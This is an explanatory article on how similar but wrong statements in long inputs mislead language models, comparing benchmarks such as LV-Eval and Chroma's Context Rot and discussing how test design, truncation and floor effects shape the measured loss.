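# How confusing facts in long inputs mislead language models, and how the effect changes with length

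## What counts as a confusing fact, and how long inputs are tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about documents that a user supplies. They sometimes answer wrongly even though the documents contain the right answer, and one cause is a similar statement elsewhere in the text. A contract may give delivery dates for two different orders, or a medical file may list a drug that the patient's brother takes. Researchers have measured how much such statements lower a model's accuracy and whether the effect grows as the documents get longer. Their results disagree in places, partly because the studies add different kinds of text and lengthen the input in different ways. Instructions that someone hides in a document in the hope that the model will follow them are a different problem.

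### Tokens, context windows and the needle test

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Context windows*, compares the window to a working memory, separate from the much larger body of text the company trained the model on. Windows have grown quickly. According to *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), Google's Gemini models could process up to 32,000 tokens until February 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro became available to a limited group of customers with a window of 1 million. By late 2026 a million-token window was ordinary, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one for all four of the company's latest models, including the cheapest.

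The number of words in a million tokens depends on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives about 555,000 words for the company's current tokenizer and about 750,000 for the older one. This matters when comparing studies, because some measure length in words. *LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, for long inputs. It labels its English texts by word count, so a text labelled 128k would be roughly 170,000 tokens with Anthropic's older tokenizer and 230,000 with the newer one.

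In 2023, Greg Kamradt published the best-known test of long inputs, which he called a needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text, such as a collection of Paul Graham's essays, and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The tester repeats the question with longer texts and with the needle at different depths, and records the scores in a grid. *LLM Context Length Testing*, the grid for a version of GPT-4 with a 128,000-token window, shows 100% in most cells, 0% in a few, and between 40% and 85% in some others.

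Those gaps soon closed. In February 2024, Pichai and Hassabis reported in *Our next-generation model* that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the needle 99% of the time in inputs as long as a million tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that three new models found it at every position in inputs up to the same length. Because the test varies only length and position, near-perfect scores seemed to show that neither mattered any more. Hong, Troynikov and Huber write in *Context Rot* that such results led to a perception that long inputs were "largely solved".

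The conclusion does not follow, because finding the needle is easier than finding information in most real documents. The needle usually shares words with the question, and nothing else in the text resembles it, so a model can find it by matching words. Yuan and colleagues call the plain version too simple, since most models can reach high scores after training for the task. OpenAI qualified the perfect scores by noting that few real tasks consist of retrieving a single, obvious answer.

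OpenAI released a harder test, OpenAI-MRCR, alongside the new models. It uses a long conversation containing two, four or eight identical requests, such as for a poem about tapirs, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. The rest of the conversation contains similar pieces, such as a short story about tapirs or a poem about frogs. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 84% at 8,000 tokens to 50% at a million, according to OpenAI figures reported by Samaa TV, although the model had a perfect score on the needle test at both lengths. By 2026, Anthropic's documentation for developers stated that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, a decline Anthropic calls context rot.

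### Five kinds of added text

Suppose a model receives a long file and the question "What was Ilse Marten's profession?" The evidence, meaning the statement that contains the right answer, is "Ilse Marten spent her whole working life as a cartographer." Everything else in the file is added text, which the tester can choose in at least five ways.

| Kind of added text | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral filler | A recipe for plum jam |
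| Passage on the same topic | An account of how engravers and printers worked together in old map workshops |
| Confusing fact | "Ilse Brandt spent her whole working life as a surgeon." |
| Rival value | "Ilse Marten spent her whole working life as a surgeon." |
| Superseded value | The same sentence about Ilse Marten the surgeon, in a file with the rule that later entries replace earlier ones, and with the cartographer entry further down |

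The passage on the same topic and the confusing fact are both distractors, which share the evidence's topic or resemble the evidence but do not answer the question.

If the file contains only the evidence and jam recipes, and the model still answers "surgeon", the word cannot have come from the added text. The model failed to find or use the evidence and drew its answer from elsewhere, perhaps from associations learned in training. A drop in accuracy from such errors is the closest a test can come to measuring the effect of length alone.

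The passage about map workshops can cause a different mistake. A model that answers "engraver" has found text on the right subject but mistaken its mention of an occupation for a statement about Ilse Marten. The passage contains no claim about her, so the model has misjudged what is relevant.

A confusing fact draws the model more strongly toward a wrong answer, because the sentence about Ilse Brandt has the same form as the evidence and differs only in the surname and the profession. If the model answers "surgeon", this shows that it found a sentence of the right form but attached it to the wrong person. Both statements can be true, so the question still has a single right answer, which a careful reader could easily give. To keep such statements compatible, LV-Eval's annotators changed a machine-written sentence that called Albert Einstein an Italian astronomer into one about an Albert Beverley.

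With a rival value in the file and no rule for choosing between the two, the question has no single right answer. The file now gives two professions for the whole of one woman's working life, and nothing in it indicates which to believe, so a model that replies "surgeon" has not misread anything. A test might still accept only "cartographer" because its designer started from that sentence. Its score would then measure how often the model's preference, perhaps for the first statement, the last, or the more plausible one, happens to match the designer's choice. The most useful reply would point out the contradiction, but such a test would count it as an error.

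The question becomes answerable again if an instruction, a date or the usual convention of a log settles which sentence holds, even if the two sentences are unchanged. "Surgeon" is then wrong again, but the mistake differs from confusing Marten with Brandt. The model has the right person and the right attribute, but has either ignored the rule or lost track of the order.

Published tests do not always separate these kinds, and their terms can be misleading. Hong and colleagues distinguish distractors from irrelevant content much as above, but one of the four distractors in their example is an opinion that the speaker withdraws in the same sentence, which makes it similar to a superseded value. Yuan and colleagues use "distracting documents" for neutral filler, meaning texts that are mostly unrelated to the question, and keep "confusing facts" for sentences that resemble the evidence. When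 two papers report different losses from "distractors", it helps to compare the actual sentences before looking for a difference between the models.

### Two ways to lengthen an input

To test whether distractors do more harm in longer inputs, an experimenter has to decide how many to include at each length. One option is to keep the number fixed and lengthen the input with neutral filler. Hong and colleagues did this with zero, one or four distractors at each of eight lengths. Yuan and colleagues also kept the number fixed, inserting the same confusing facts into the short and long versions of each text.

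The other option is a fixed share, where the number of distractors rises in step with the length. Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context*, a public ranking of models on long inputs, uses two tasks from the RULER benchmark that come close to this. In both, the length setting controls how many extra passages go in, so these passages make up nearly everything besides the evidence at any length. Mai and Attia call them distractor passages, but many are probably closer to neutral filler, because they come from the same collection of questions and texts and nobody wrote them to resemble the evidence.

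The two options exclude each other for a simple arithmetical reason. If every distractor is *d* tokens long, then

share = (count × *d*) / length of the input.

An experiment that changes the length of the input cannot keep both the number of confusing facts and their share of the input constant.

The choice can affect what the experiment appears to show. For example, a model might be unaffected by length, but each distractor might have an independent 2% chance of leading it to a wrong answer. With *n* distractors, its accuracy would be 0.98 to the power *n*. The fixed-count test below always uses four distractors, and the fixed-share test uses one for every thousand tokens.

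| Length of input | Accuracy, fixed count | Accuracy, fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 92% (4 distractors) | 92% (4 distractors) |
| 16,000 tokens | 92% (4 distractors) | 72% (16 distractors) |
| 64,000 tokens | 92% (4 distractors) | 27% (64 distractors) |

A reader who saw only the middle column would conclude that length is harmless, while the last column alone would make it look very harmful, although both describe the same model. The two tests would also disagree about a second imaginary model, for which the harm depends on the proportion of the text that misleads. A fixed-share test would show the same accuracy at every length, while a fixed-count test would show accuracy rising with length, because each added page of filler dilutes the distractors.

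Real models may behave in both ways at once, and may also miss the evidence more often as filler is added. Running the test with filler but no distractors, at the same lengths, measures that last effect. Without this baseline, falling accuracy in a fixed-count test could mean that distractors have become more harmful or only that everything in the input has become harder to find.

Some well-known tests fit neither design. In OpenAI-MRCR, the number of identical requests stays at two, four or eight, while the surrounding conversation gets longer and includes more near misses. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall from 84% to 50% comes from length and how much from the extra near misses. In Graphwalks, another OpenAI test, the model traces connections through a network of points, and a longer input means a larger network. Hong and colleagues object that the task also gets harder as the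 input grows, so the effect of length is hard to isolate.

### Measuring the loss

There are two common ways to express the gap between the scores with and without distractors. The absolute loss is the difference in points, and the relative loss is that difference divided by the score without distractors.

Suppose a model scores 80 on short inputs without confusing facts and 60 with them. The absolute loss is 20 points and the relative loss is 25%. On very long inputs, the same model scores 8 without confusing facts and 4 with them, so the absolute loss is 4 points and the relative loss is 50%. Confusing facts therefore do a fifth as much damage in the very long inputs when measured by absolute loss, but twice as much when measured by relative loss.

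The small absolute loss comes from a floor effect. Scores cannot fall below zero, so a model that starts at 8 can lose at most 8 points, however badly the confusing facts mislead it. Relative loss corrects for this but becomes unreliable near zero. If the test has a hundred questions, the drop from 8 to 4 is a difference of only four questions, and chance could account for much of it. The two underlying scores are therefore more informative than either loss alone.

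Floor effects are especially likely when the input is longer than the model's context window. Yuan and colleagues handled such inputs by cutting out the middle and joining the beginning to the end. If the window is an eighth as long as the input, evidence in a random place survives the cut only about 12.5% of the time, which limits the score a model can earn by answering from the text. The cut can also remove the confusing facts. Yuan and colleagues found that confusing facts lowered scores less as the input grew, and they attribute this to both the lower starting score and the missing confusing facts.

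A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how the model failed. A model asked about Ilse Marten can give the distractor's answer ("surgeon"), invent one that appears nowhere in the file ("baker"), or reply that the file does not contain the answer. Only "surgeon" ties the error directly to the distractor, so researchers have to read the wrong answers to establish that link, as Yuan and colleagues did for one model. The word "hallucination" is ambiguous here because Hong and colleagues apply it to answers taken from a distractor, while many people reserve it for invented answers.

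Hong and colleagues also give an example of a mistaken abstention. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, had to work out from a long chat history how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. The history gave the dates, and the answer was six, but the model replied that it could not tell because the dates were missing. Most scoring schemes treat such a reply the same as a confident wrong number, but the reply gives the user a reason to check. Abstaining is the right response when the text gives conflicting values and no rule for choosing between them, or when truncation has removed the evidence.

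## The LV-Eval benchmark: the same questions with and without confusing facts

LV-Eval, published in 2024, made inserting confusing facts a standard step in building a benchmark. Yuan and colleagues also tested five models on some of the same questions with and without those facts, which shows how much the facts alone lower the scores. All five are small open models from 2023, so their scores are outdated. The comparison is still worth examining because its tables only partly support the paper's conclusion about length.

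### Building the texts

LV-Eval has 1,729 questions, each paired with texts of 16k, 32k, 64k, 128k and 256k. These labels count words in the six English datasets and characters in the five Chinese ones. Only 1,331 of the questions are distinct, because two of the datasets each repeat a single question 200 times, with the evidence at a different depth each time. Some questions are single-hop, meaning that one piece of evidence answers them. Others are multi-hop, meaning that the model has to combine several pieces, such as the name of a film's director from one passage and the date of the director's death from another.

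Yuan and colleagues built each text from the documents that contain the evidence, adding documents from other, unused questions until the text was long enough. They then shuffled and numbered the passages. The two repeated questions form the datasets factrecall-en and factrecall-zh, which work like a needle test. Their filler comes from a collection of English books and from the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*.

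Six of the eleven datasets contain confusing facts. GPT-4 drafted two sentences similar to each original fact, and two master's students in linguistics spent three days checking the drafts for 557 questions. They rewrote drafts that were too unlike the evidence to mislead a model, or that contradicted it. For example, they renamed the Italian astronomer Albert Beverley to avoid a contradiction. The sentences went into the text at random positions. Their number is the same at every length, so their share of the text is about 16 times smaller in the longest version than in the shortest.

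A model might also answer from memory without using the text. To prevent this, annotators replaced keywords throughout the question, the answer and the text. In factrecall-en, the scientist "widely acclaimed as the foundational figure of modern physics" is now Ludwig Beethoven. Yuan and colleagues checked the method by asking the questions from one multi-hop dataset without any text. Yi-6B-200k, a model with a 200,000-token window, scored 16.11 with the original keywords and 6.06 with the replacements. However, some models detect the altered fact and answer with the real one, which the scoring counts as an error.

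The scoring has two stages for most datasets. Annotators marked the keywords in each correct answer, and a reply that contains too few of them gets zero. The threshold is 40% of the keywords in English and 20% in Chinese. A reply that passes receives an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of the reply's words that appear in the correct answer) with recall *R* (the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply):

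F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

This calculation ignores common words such as "the" and "of". The first stage is needed because plain F1 can give a wrong reply a high score. If the correct answer is "Attention is all you need", the reply "CNN is all you need" matches four words out of five and scores 0.80, while "Attention matters" scores only 0.29. With "attention" as the keyword, the CNN reply scores zero. Since a correct reply in different words can still lose points, a score of 40 does not mean the model answered 40% of the questions correctly.

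### Losses at the shortest length

At any one length, the two versions of a text differ only in the inserted sentences, so a consistent gap between their scores must come from those sentences. Models also generally did better on two single-hop datasets that have no confusing facts, but this is weaker evidence because those datasets ask different questions.

The clearest drops in score on varied questions were on multifieldqa-en, a set of 101 single-hop English questions. At 16k, ChatGLM3-6B-32k, a Chinese model with a 32,000-token window, scored 41.46 without confusing facts in the text and 31.97 with them. The other models' scores fell by between 0.47 and 4.89 points. Because ChatGLM3 was the strongest model in this comparison, Yuan and colleagues suggest that powerful models may be more susceptible to confusing information.

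That suggestion rests on absolute losses. The percentages below are relative losses, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Context window | Loss at 16k, original keywords | Loss at 16k, replaced keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 32k | 9.49 points (23%) | 8.14 points (24%) |
| LongChat-7B | 32k | 4.89 points (24%) | 3.30 points (22%) |
| Yi-6B | 200k | 4.76 points (28%) | 2.68 points (21%) |
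| Vicuna-7B | 16k | 0.47 points (5%) | 1.78 points (22%) |
| Llama2-7B | 4k | 0.60 points (6%) | none (gain of 0.38) |

On questions with replaced keywords, adding confusing facts lowered the scores of four of the five models by between 21% and 24%, although their starting scores ranged from 8 to 34. ChatGLM3 lost more points mainly because it started with a higher score. Llama 2's context window holds less than a quarter of the text, so its input often contained neither the evidence nor the confusing facts.

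Confusing facts did not consistently lower scores on hotpotwikiqa, a set of 124 multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia. With keywords replaced in both versions, models scored higher with confusing facts than without them in 14 of 25 comparisons (five models at five lengths). At 32k, Yi-6B scored 13.77 without confusing facts and 18.94 with them.

One possible reason is that the ordinary filler in this dataset is already confusing. Yuan and colleagues describe a question about when the director of the film *Nallavan Vazhvan* died. One passage names the director as P. Neelakantan, and another gives his full name, Palaniyaandi Neelakantan, and the correct date in 2003. Llama 3 instead gave the 1988 death date of a Spanish film actor. The actor's biography was one of the numbered passages, so the model could make this error without an inserted sentence. The abbreviated first name may have contributed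 by preventing an exact match.

The most dramatic result was in Chinese fact recall at 16k, where ChatGLM3 scored 91.83 with only the keywords replaced, 81.58 with only confusing facts added, and 0 with both. With the original keywords, the right answer was the real physicist, so knowledge from training may have helped the model reject the wrong name. After the replacement, the two names in the text were Beethoven and Beckham, neither of whom was a physicist.

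The same combination of changes in English lowered ChatGLM3's score only from 100 to 91.5. Each dataset consists of one question in 200 positions, so this difference might come from the particular names rather than from a greater resistance to confusing facts in English. In Chinese, Beethoven and Beckham begin with the same character, which could make it easier to start writing the wrong name. Checking this would require tests with other pairs of names.

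Yuan and colleagues found a similar contrast in the wrong answers of a model they identify as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At 16k, the confusing fact misled the model in every Chinese case, where it always answered "Beckham", but in only 32% of the English cases. They may have mislabeled the model, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores only 2.72 on the English version in the paper's main results. A variant with a million-token window scores 68 in English and 0 in Chinese, which exactly matches those error rates.

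### Does the loss shrink with length?

Yuan and colleagues attribute the smaller losses in longer texts to truncation and lower starting scores. If these fully explain the trend, the models were no better at resisting confusing facts in longer texts.

In English fact recall, truncation limits the score ChatGLM3 can reach. Yuan and colleagues put the limit at 100% for the two shortest lengths and at 50%, 25% and 12.5% for the others. With replaced keywords and no confusing facts, the model scored 100, 98.5, 49.5, 25 and 13. It therefore found the evidence almost every time the truncated text still contained it, so the steep decline is not evidence about its ability to read longer texts.

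Truncation can also raise a score by removing the confusing facts. In Chinese fact recall with both changes, ChatGLM3's score rose from 0 at 16k to 2 at 32k and 12.5 at 64k, while its score without confusing facts fell from 91.83 to 78 and then 41. If each text contains two confusing facts at independent random positions and truncation keeps a share *c* of the text, both facts are removed with probability (1 − *c*)². If the model also picks a confusing fact whenever one remains, its expected score is its score without confusing facts multiplied by that probability.

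| Length | Share kept (*c*) | Score without confusing facts | Expected score with them | Actual score with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 1 | 91.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 32k | 1 | 78.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 64k | 1/2 | 41.00 | 10.3 | 12.50 |
| 128k | 1/4 | 17.17 | 9.7 | 9.00 |
| 256k | 1/8 | 8.50 | 6.5 | 7.00 |

The expected scores come from a rough calculation, not from the paper, but they are close to the actual scores. The loss shrinks from 92 points to 1.5 even though the calculation assumes that a visible confusing fact is equally harmful at every length.

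The table compares relative losses on multifieldqa-en for ChatGLM3, whose window covers only the shorter texts, and Yi-6B, whose window probably covers all but the longest. It uses the versions with replaced keywords, and the percentages are again calculated from the paper's scores.

| Length | ChatGLM3, without → with | Relative loss | Yi-6B, without → with | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
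| 16k | 33.54 → 25.40 | 24% | 12.69 → 10.01 | 21% |
| 32k | 17.27 → 12.78 | 26% | 13.67 → 9.24 | 32% |
| 64k | 12.15 → 12.32 | none | 11.05 → 8.83 | 20% |
| 128k | 8.94 → 9.89 | none | 7.30 → 5.98 | 18% |
| 256k | 4.44 → 4.24 | 5% | 5.70 → 4.69 | 18% |

ChatGLM3 lost about a quarter of its score to confusing facts at the two shortest lengths. It showed no clear loss at longer lengths, where the text no longer fit in its context window. Yi-6B's absolute loss fell from 2.68 points to 1.01 as the text got longer, but its relative loss barely changed apart from a peak at 32k. Most of the apparent improvement is therefore a floor effect, meaning that scores were already so low that they had less room to fall.

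Yi-6B's figures are too low to be strong evidence on their own. With 101 questions, losing one point is equivalent to losing about one fully correct answer. Yi-6B's relative losses were also much less regular with the original keywords, at 28%, 27%, 10%, 25% and zero.

Yi-6B starts with higher scores on English fact recall. With replaced keywords, it lost 40%, 41%, 33% and 37% of its score at 16k, 32k, 64k and 128k, then 14% at 256k, where the text no longer fitted its window. The share of confusing facts in the text fell eightfold between 16k and 128k, so if the harm depended on that share, the loss should have fallen much further. On multifieldqa-zh, the Chinese counterpart of multifieldqa-en, ChatGLM3's loss even grew between 16k and 32k, from 12.5 points to 15.8, or from 28% of its score to 39%.

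Together, the tables give little reason to think that confusing facts do less harm when a model can read the whole text. They also do not show the harm growing steadily with length, although Hong and colleagues found in their needle tests that distractors did more harm in longer inputs. LV-Eval is poorly suited to settling this disagreement because only one of the five models compared had a context window large enough for most of the lengths.

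### Scores that a truncated text cannot explain

The calculations above use the results with replaced keywords because some scores with the original keywords are higher than a model could get by answering from the text. LongChat-7B has a 32,000-token window, so the evidence in a 256k text should fall inside it at most about one time in eight. Yet at that length it scored 85.75 on English fact recall without confusing facts or replaced keywords, and 7 after the keywords were replaced.

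LongChat probably learned the answer to the original question in training. That question is about the founding figure of modern physics, and a model can name Einstein without finding the evidence in the input, but it needs the evidence to answer Beethoven.

ChatGLM3 relied on memory in Chinese but apparently not in English. Without confusing facts, its English scores were the same with both sets of keywords and fell along with the share of the text it could see. In Chinese, with the original keywords, it scored 58.23 at 256k, far above the 12.5% ceiling implied by that share.

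These answers from memory distort the measured effect of confusing facts. When Yuan and colleagues added confusing facts to the Chinese texts and kept the original keywords, ChatGLM3's score at 256k, the greatest length, fell by 75%, from 58.23 to 14.5. This was the model's largest loss in this version of the test. In most cases at that length, however, the evidence was missing from the input, so the confusing facts probably replaced an answer from memory. The loss therefore does not prove that confusing facts do more harm in longer texts.

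At 16k, the score instead rises with confusing facts, from 63.19 to 81.58. The scoring method may partly explain this. With 200 texts, marking each reply right or wrong would give a multiple of 0.5, so some replies must have earned partial credit. The confusing facts might have changed how the model worded its answer as well as which name it chose.

### Newer models on the same texts

Yuan and colleagues later added larger models to their main results, but tested them only on the finished texts, which contain both confusing facts and replaced keywords. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 83 on Chinese fact recall at 16k and 76.5 at 128k, so not every model collapses as ChatGLM3 did. Llama-3.1-70B, from Meta, scored 85.2 in English at 16k but only 17 in Chinese, so model size alone did not solve the problem in Chinese.

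Later papers often changed the scoring, which makes their numbers hard to compare with the originals. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) counts only how many keywords a reply contains, because the original method marked many correct replies wrong. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) also uses looser scoring and gives Qwen2.5-72B a score of 60.4 at 16k, while that model's eleven scores in the LV-Eval paper average about 42. *EpMAN* (2025), which proposes a different form of attention, uses a language model to judge the answers on multifieldqa-en.

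Scores within one paper can still show how much of a decline comes from the way a model handles length. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* compares Qwen2.5-7B with and without a method for reading texts longer than those in its training. Without the method, its average score falls from 55.9 at 16k to 13.6 at 128k and 0.5 at 256k. With the method, it scores 41.1 at 128k and 36.9 at 256k. The confusing facts are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. Even with the method, a decline of 19 points remains by 256k, and the report cannot show whether confusing facts contribute to it because it has no run without them.

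Small models have also become steadier under the original scoring. *TriAttention* (2026), which describes a faster way to run language models, also gives reference scores for the unmodified models. These are their scores on multifieldqa-en, beside ChatGLM3's from the LV-Eval paper, all with confusing facts and replaced keywords.

| Model | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 25.40 | 12.78 | 12.32 |
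| Qwen2-7B | 30.14 | 25.83 | 25.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.19 | 32.95 | 36.77 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 33.14 | 31.90 | 31.27 |

ChatGLM3 lost half its score between 16k and 64k, while Ministral-3-8B lost less than two points and Llama-3.2-3B gained slightly. For the newer models, neither the added filler nor the fixed set of confusing facts seems to have become much more harmful over this range. The confusing facts could still be lowering each model's score by several points at every length, but checking this would require a run without them.

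At 128k, some scores are again so low that even a severe effect of confusing facts could remove only a few points. *Artificial Hippocampus Networks for Efficient Long-Context Modeling* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 4.41, 3.62 and 4.99 for Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion model scored higher (5.34) when it could use only a 32,000-token portion of the text. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* gives 41.1 for the same 7-billion model at this length, so an LV-Eval score means little without its scoring method and window settings.

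Researchers still use LV-Eval mainly to compare techniques for long inputs. For instance, *Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context* (Sheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses several of its datasets to test a system that selects relevant passages before a model answers. Repeating the original comparison with a current model would be fairly simple, because the public data list the confusing facts separately and a tester could remove them. The tester would also have to check whether the model had trained on the published questions and answers, since, as Yuan and colleagues anticipated, such a model could score well without being any better at telling similar facts apart.

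## Needle tests with near-copies of the answer added as the input grows

LV-Eval left it unclear whether confusing facts do more harm in longer texts, because most of the models tested could not read the longer texts in full. In *Context Rot*, published by the software company Chroma in July 2025, Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the inputs within each model's context window. They added distractors to needle tests for much stronger models and found that the harm grew with length. Later tests with other kinds of near-copies had more varied results, and a model from 2026 makes almost no errors on one of them.

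### The design of *Context Rot*

Hong and colleagues tested 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, although not every model was included in every experiment. They used two haystacks, one of Paul Graham's essays and one of scientific papers. They sorted the passages in each by topic and picked a common topic, so that a needle on it would blend in. They chose writing advice for the essays and, for the papers, rerankers, which are programs that reorder search results by relevance. They then searched each haystack for the ten passages closest to their question and read them to confirm that none contained an answer.

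Each model answered the question with the needle at 11 positions in inputs of eight different lengths. GPT-4.1 graded the replies. Hong and colleagues had first graded about 500 replies by hand and revised GPT-4.1's instructions until its grades matched theirs more than 99% of the time.

The distractor experiment used an easy needle for each topic, worded much like the question. For the essays, the question was about the best writing advice the speaker got from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. One of the four handwritten distractors reads: "The best writing tip I received from my college professor was to write everyday." This is wrong because the advice comes from a professor rather than a classmate. Each of the other three also has one disqualifying detail.

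| Advice in the distractor | Detail that rules it out |
|---|---|
| Write every day | It came from a professor |
| Write each essay in five styles | It was the worst advice, not the best |
| Write each essay in three styles | The classmate was from high school |
| Write each essay in four styles | The speaker no longer considers it the best |

The models saw the needle alone, with one distractor, or with all four, and the distractors went in at random positions.

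### More harm in longer inputs

Hong and colleagues found that a single distractor lowered accuracy and that four lowered it further. The loss grew as the input got longer, even for the strongest models they tested. They show the accuracies in charts and give no percentages in the text, so the size of the loss is hard to compare with LV-Eval's.

The loss caused by the four distractor sentences grew even though they made up a smaller share of the longer texts, so it did not depend on that share. Nor can the growing loss be explained by models overlooking the needle more often in longer inputs, because a model that overlooks the needle fails with or without distractors, which lowers both scores. The gap widens only if models answer more and more questions correctly without distractors but incorrectly with them. LV-Eval's losses shrank because of near-zero scores and truncated texts. Neither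 problem applies here, since the inputs fitted the context windows and models generally did well on the easy needles at all lengths when there were no distractors.

Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others, and these differences also grew as the input got longer. When the essay needle was placed in the scientific papers, the high-school distractor lowered accuracy most. With all four distractors present, the models' wrong answers came most often from that distractor and the one about the worst advice.

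Shared wording explains only part of this pattern. The question contains the phrase "writing advice I got", while the needle uses "tip" and "received". The two distractors that most often misled models use the question's wording, but so does the withdrawn opinion. It repeats the question's whole description of the advice word for word, so a model that merely matched words should have chosen it most often. Its closing words, "but not anymore", may be easier to notice than a remark about high school, but four distractors are too few to test such explanations.

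The experiment's main weakness is its small number of sentences, with one needle and four distractors for each of two topics. With 11 needle positions, a model gives only 11 answers at each length for a particular haystack and set of distractors, so one more error lowers its score by nine points. Averages over many models are steadier, but they still depend on the same few sentences. Chroma also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells software that retrieves relevant passages so that a model does not have to read everything, and customers have more reason to buy it if models are unreliable on long inputs. The company released its code, needles and distractors, so others can repeat the tests.

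### The wording of the needle and the order of the filler

Hong and colleagues also varied the needle and the haystack without adding distractors. They wrote eight needles for each topic, some closer in meaning to the question than others. They measured closeness by averaging the results of five embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On short inputs, the better language models found even the needles least like the question. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the closer ones. Because the models had found the same needles in short inputs, the needles' difficulty alone cannot explain the drop.

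This result may help explain the one with distractors. In both experiments, the model must make a finer judgment than in the plain needle test, either to recognize a loosely worded answer or to reject a closely worded wrong one. As inputs grow, such judgments seem to become less reliable before the simplest searches do. Hong and colleagues did not examine what happens inside the models, so this explanation is a guess.

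The filler also affected accuracy. In the essay haystack, models found needles about rerankers much more easily than needles about writing, which resembled the surrounding text. In the scientific papers, the needle's topic made almost no difference. Hong and colleagues drew no general conclusion because they had tested only two haystacks.

Shuffling the sentences of a haystack had a more consistent effect: all 18 models did better on the shuffled text than on the coherent essay. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a needle interrupts the argument of a coherent essay and so should stand out more there than among sentences in random order. Both versions had the same length and the same sentences, so the order of the filler alone can affect the score, even when the filler is irrelevant to the question.

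Two further experiments did not use needles. In one, models answered 306 questions about chat histories, using either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or an extract of about 300 tokens with only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the extract, but the full histories contained both irrelevant text and some distractors, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. In the other, models had to copy a single word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere among them, such as "apples" among many repetitions of "apple". Accuracy fell as the sequence grew, but the output grew too, which gave the models more chances to make a mistake.

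### Text made entirely of similar statements

A long text with four distractors is an easier test than a legal code or a parts catalogue, where nearly every sentence has the same form. *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2025) uses similarly uniform texts, made of up to 2,048 short clauses such as "Everyone who is happy is rich" and "Mary is happy". The model receives a further statement, such as "Mary is not rich", and has to name the clauses that together contradict it. A clause such as "Nina is rich" has the same form and some of the same words but is not part of the contradiction.

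Among thousands of random clauses about the same people, some would contradict each other by accident. Sileo used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to find and remove these conflicts. Sileo also used the prover to confirm that the contradiction in the answer disappeared if any one of the answer's clauses was missing. This guaranteed that each question had exactly one right answer, and few tests of distractors offer such a strong guarantee.

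The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several versions of Llama 3. All scored nearly perfectly on the plain needle test up to at least 32,000 tokens. On this task, their accuracy had already dropped sharply at 128 clauses, or roughly 1,600 tokens. When the answer consisted of two clauses, no model scored above 20% at 1,024 clauses, or about 12,500 tokens.

The number of distractors rises with length, so the decline alone cannot show which is responsible. Sileo repeated the test with sentences from Paul Graham's essays in place of the irrelevant clauses. Scores were much higher, even though the number of sentences was the same and the essay sentences were probably longer, so the gap comes from the kind of text. The essays also hid differences between models. With a single clause to find, Gemini 1.5 Flash far outperformed the other models when the filler was similar clauses, but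 this advantage would have been hard to notice with essays as filler.

These models are now old, and a test of newer ones found no such gap. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave models a list of scientific papers with their references and asked whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another. They also asked which of several papers the chain reaches, or how many it reaches. They filled the rest of the input with source code, essays, books, Wikipedia passages or additional citation networks. The additional networks have the same form as the evidence, so they should be the most confusing filler.

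At 200,000 tokens, the kind of filler had no clear effect. Across the five kinds, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 41% and 50%, Qwen3.5-35B between 38% and 46%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash between 72% and 88%. Gemini scored lowest with source code (72%) and Wikipedia (73%). No difference between any two kinds of filler was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

However, this is weak evidence that newer models ignore similar text. Every question already came with at least two citation networks, each containing false trails as long as the true path. A model given essays as filler therefore still faced distractors, and the extra networks only added more. Each kind of filler also had at most 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points.

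In a separate experiment, Tran and Saparov varied input length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens and chose the type of filler at random. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, but with samples of this size the drop could be due to chance. The number of steps in the chain mattered more than input length. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered at least 83% of questions correctly when the chain contained up to 16 papers, but only 59% when it contained 32.

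### Near misses in a list of words

Near-copies had a much larger effect on recent models in a test of alphabetical order. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models a long list of words and asked them to find a run of consecutive words in alphabetical order. In the synthetic version, the words are random strings of eight letters, the run is five words long, and the list is about 128,000 tokens long. In the other version, the words come from real documents of up to 365,000 tokens, and the run is six to ten words long.

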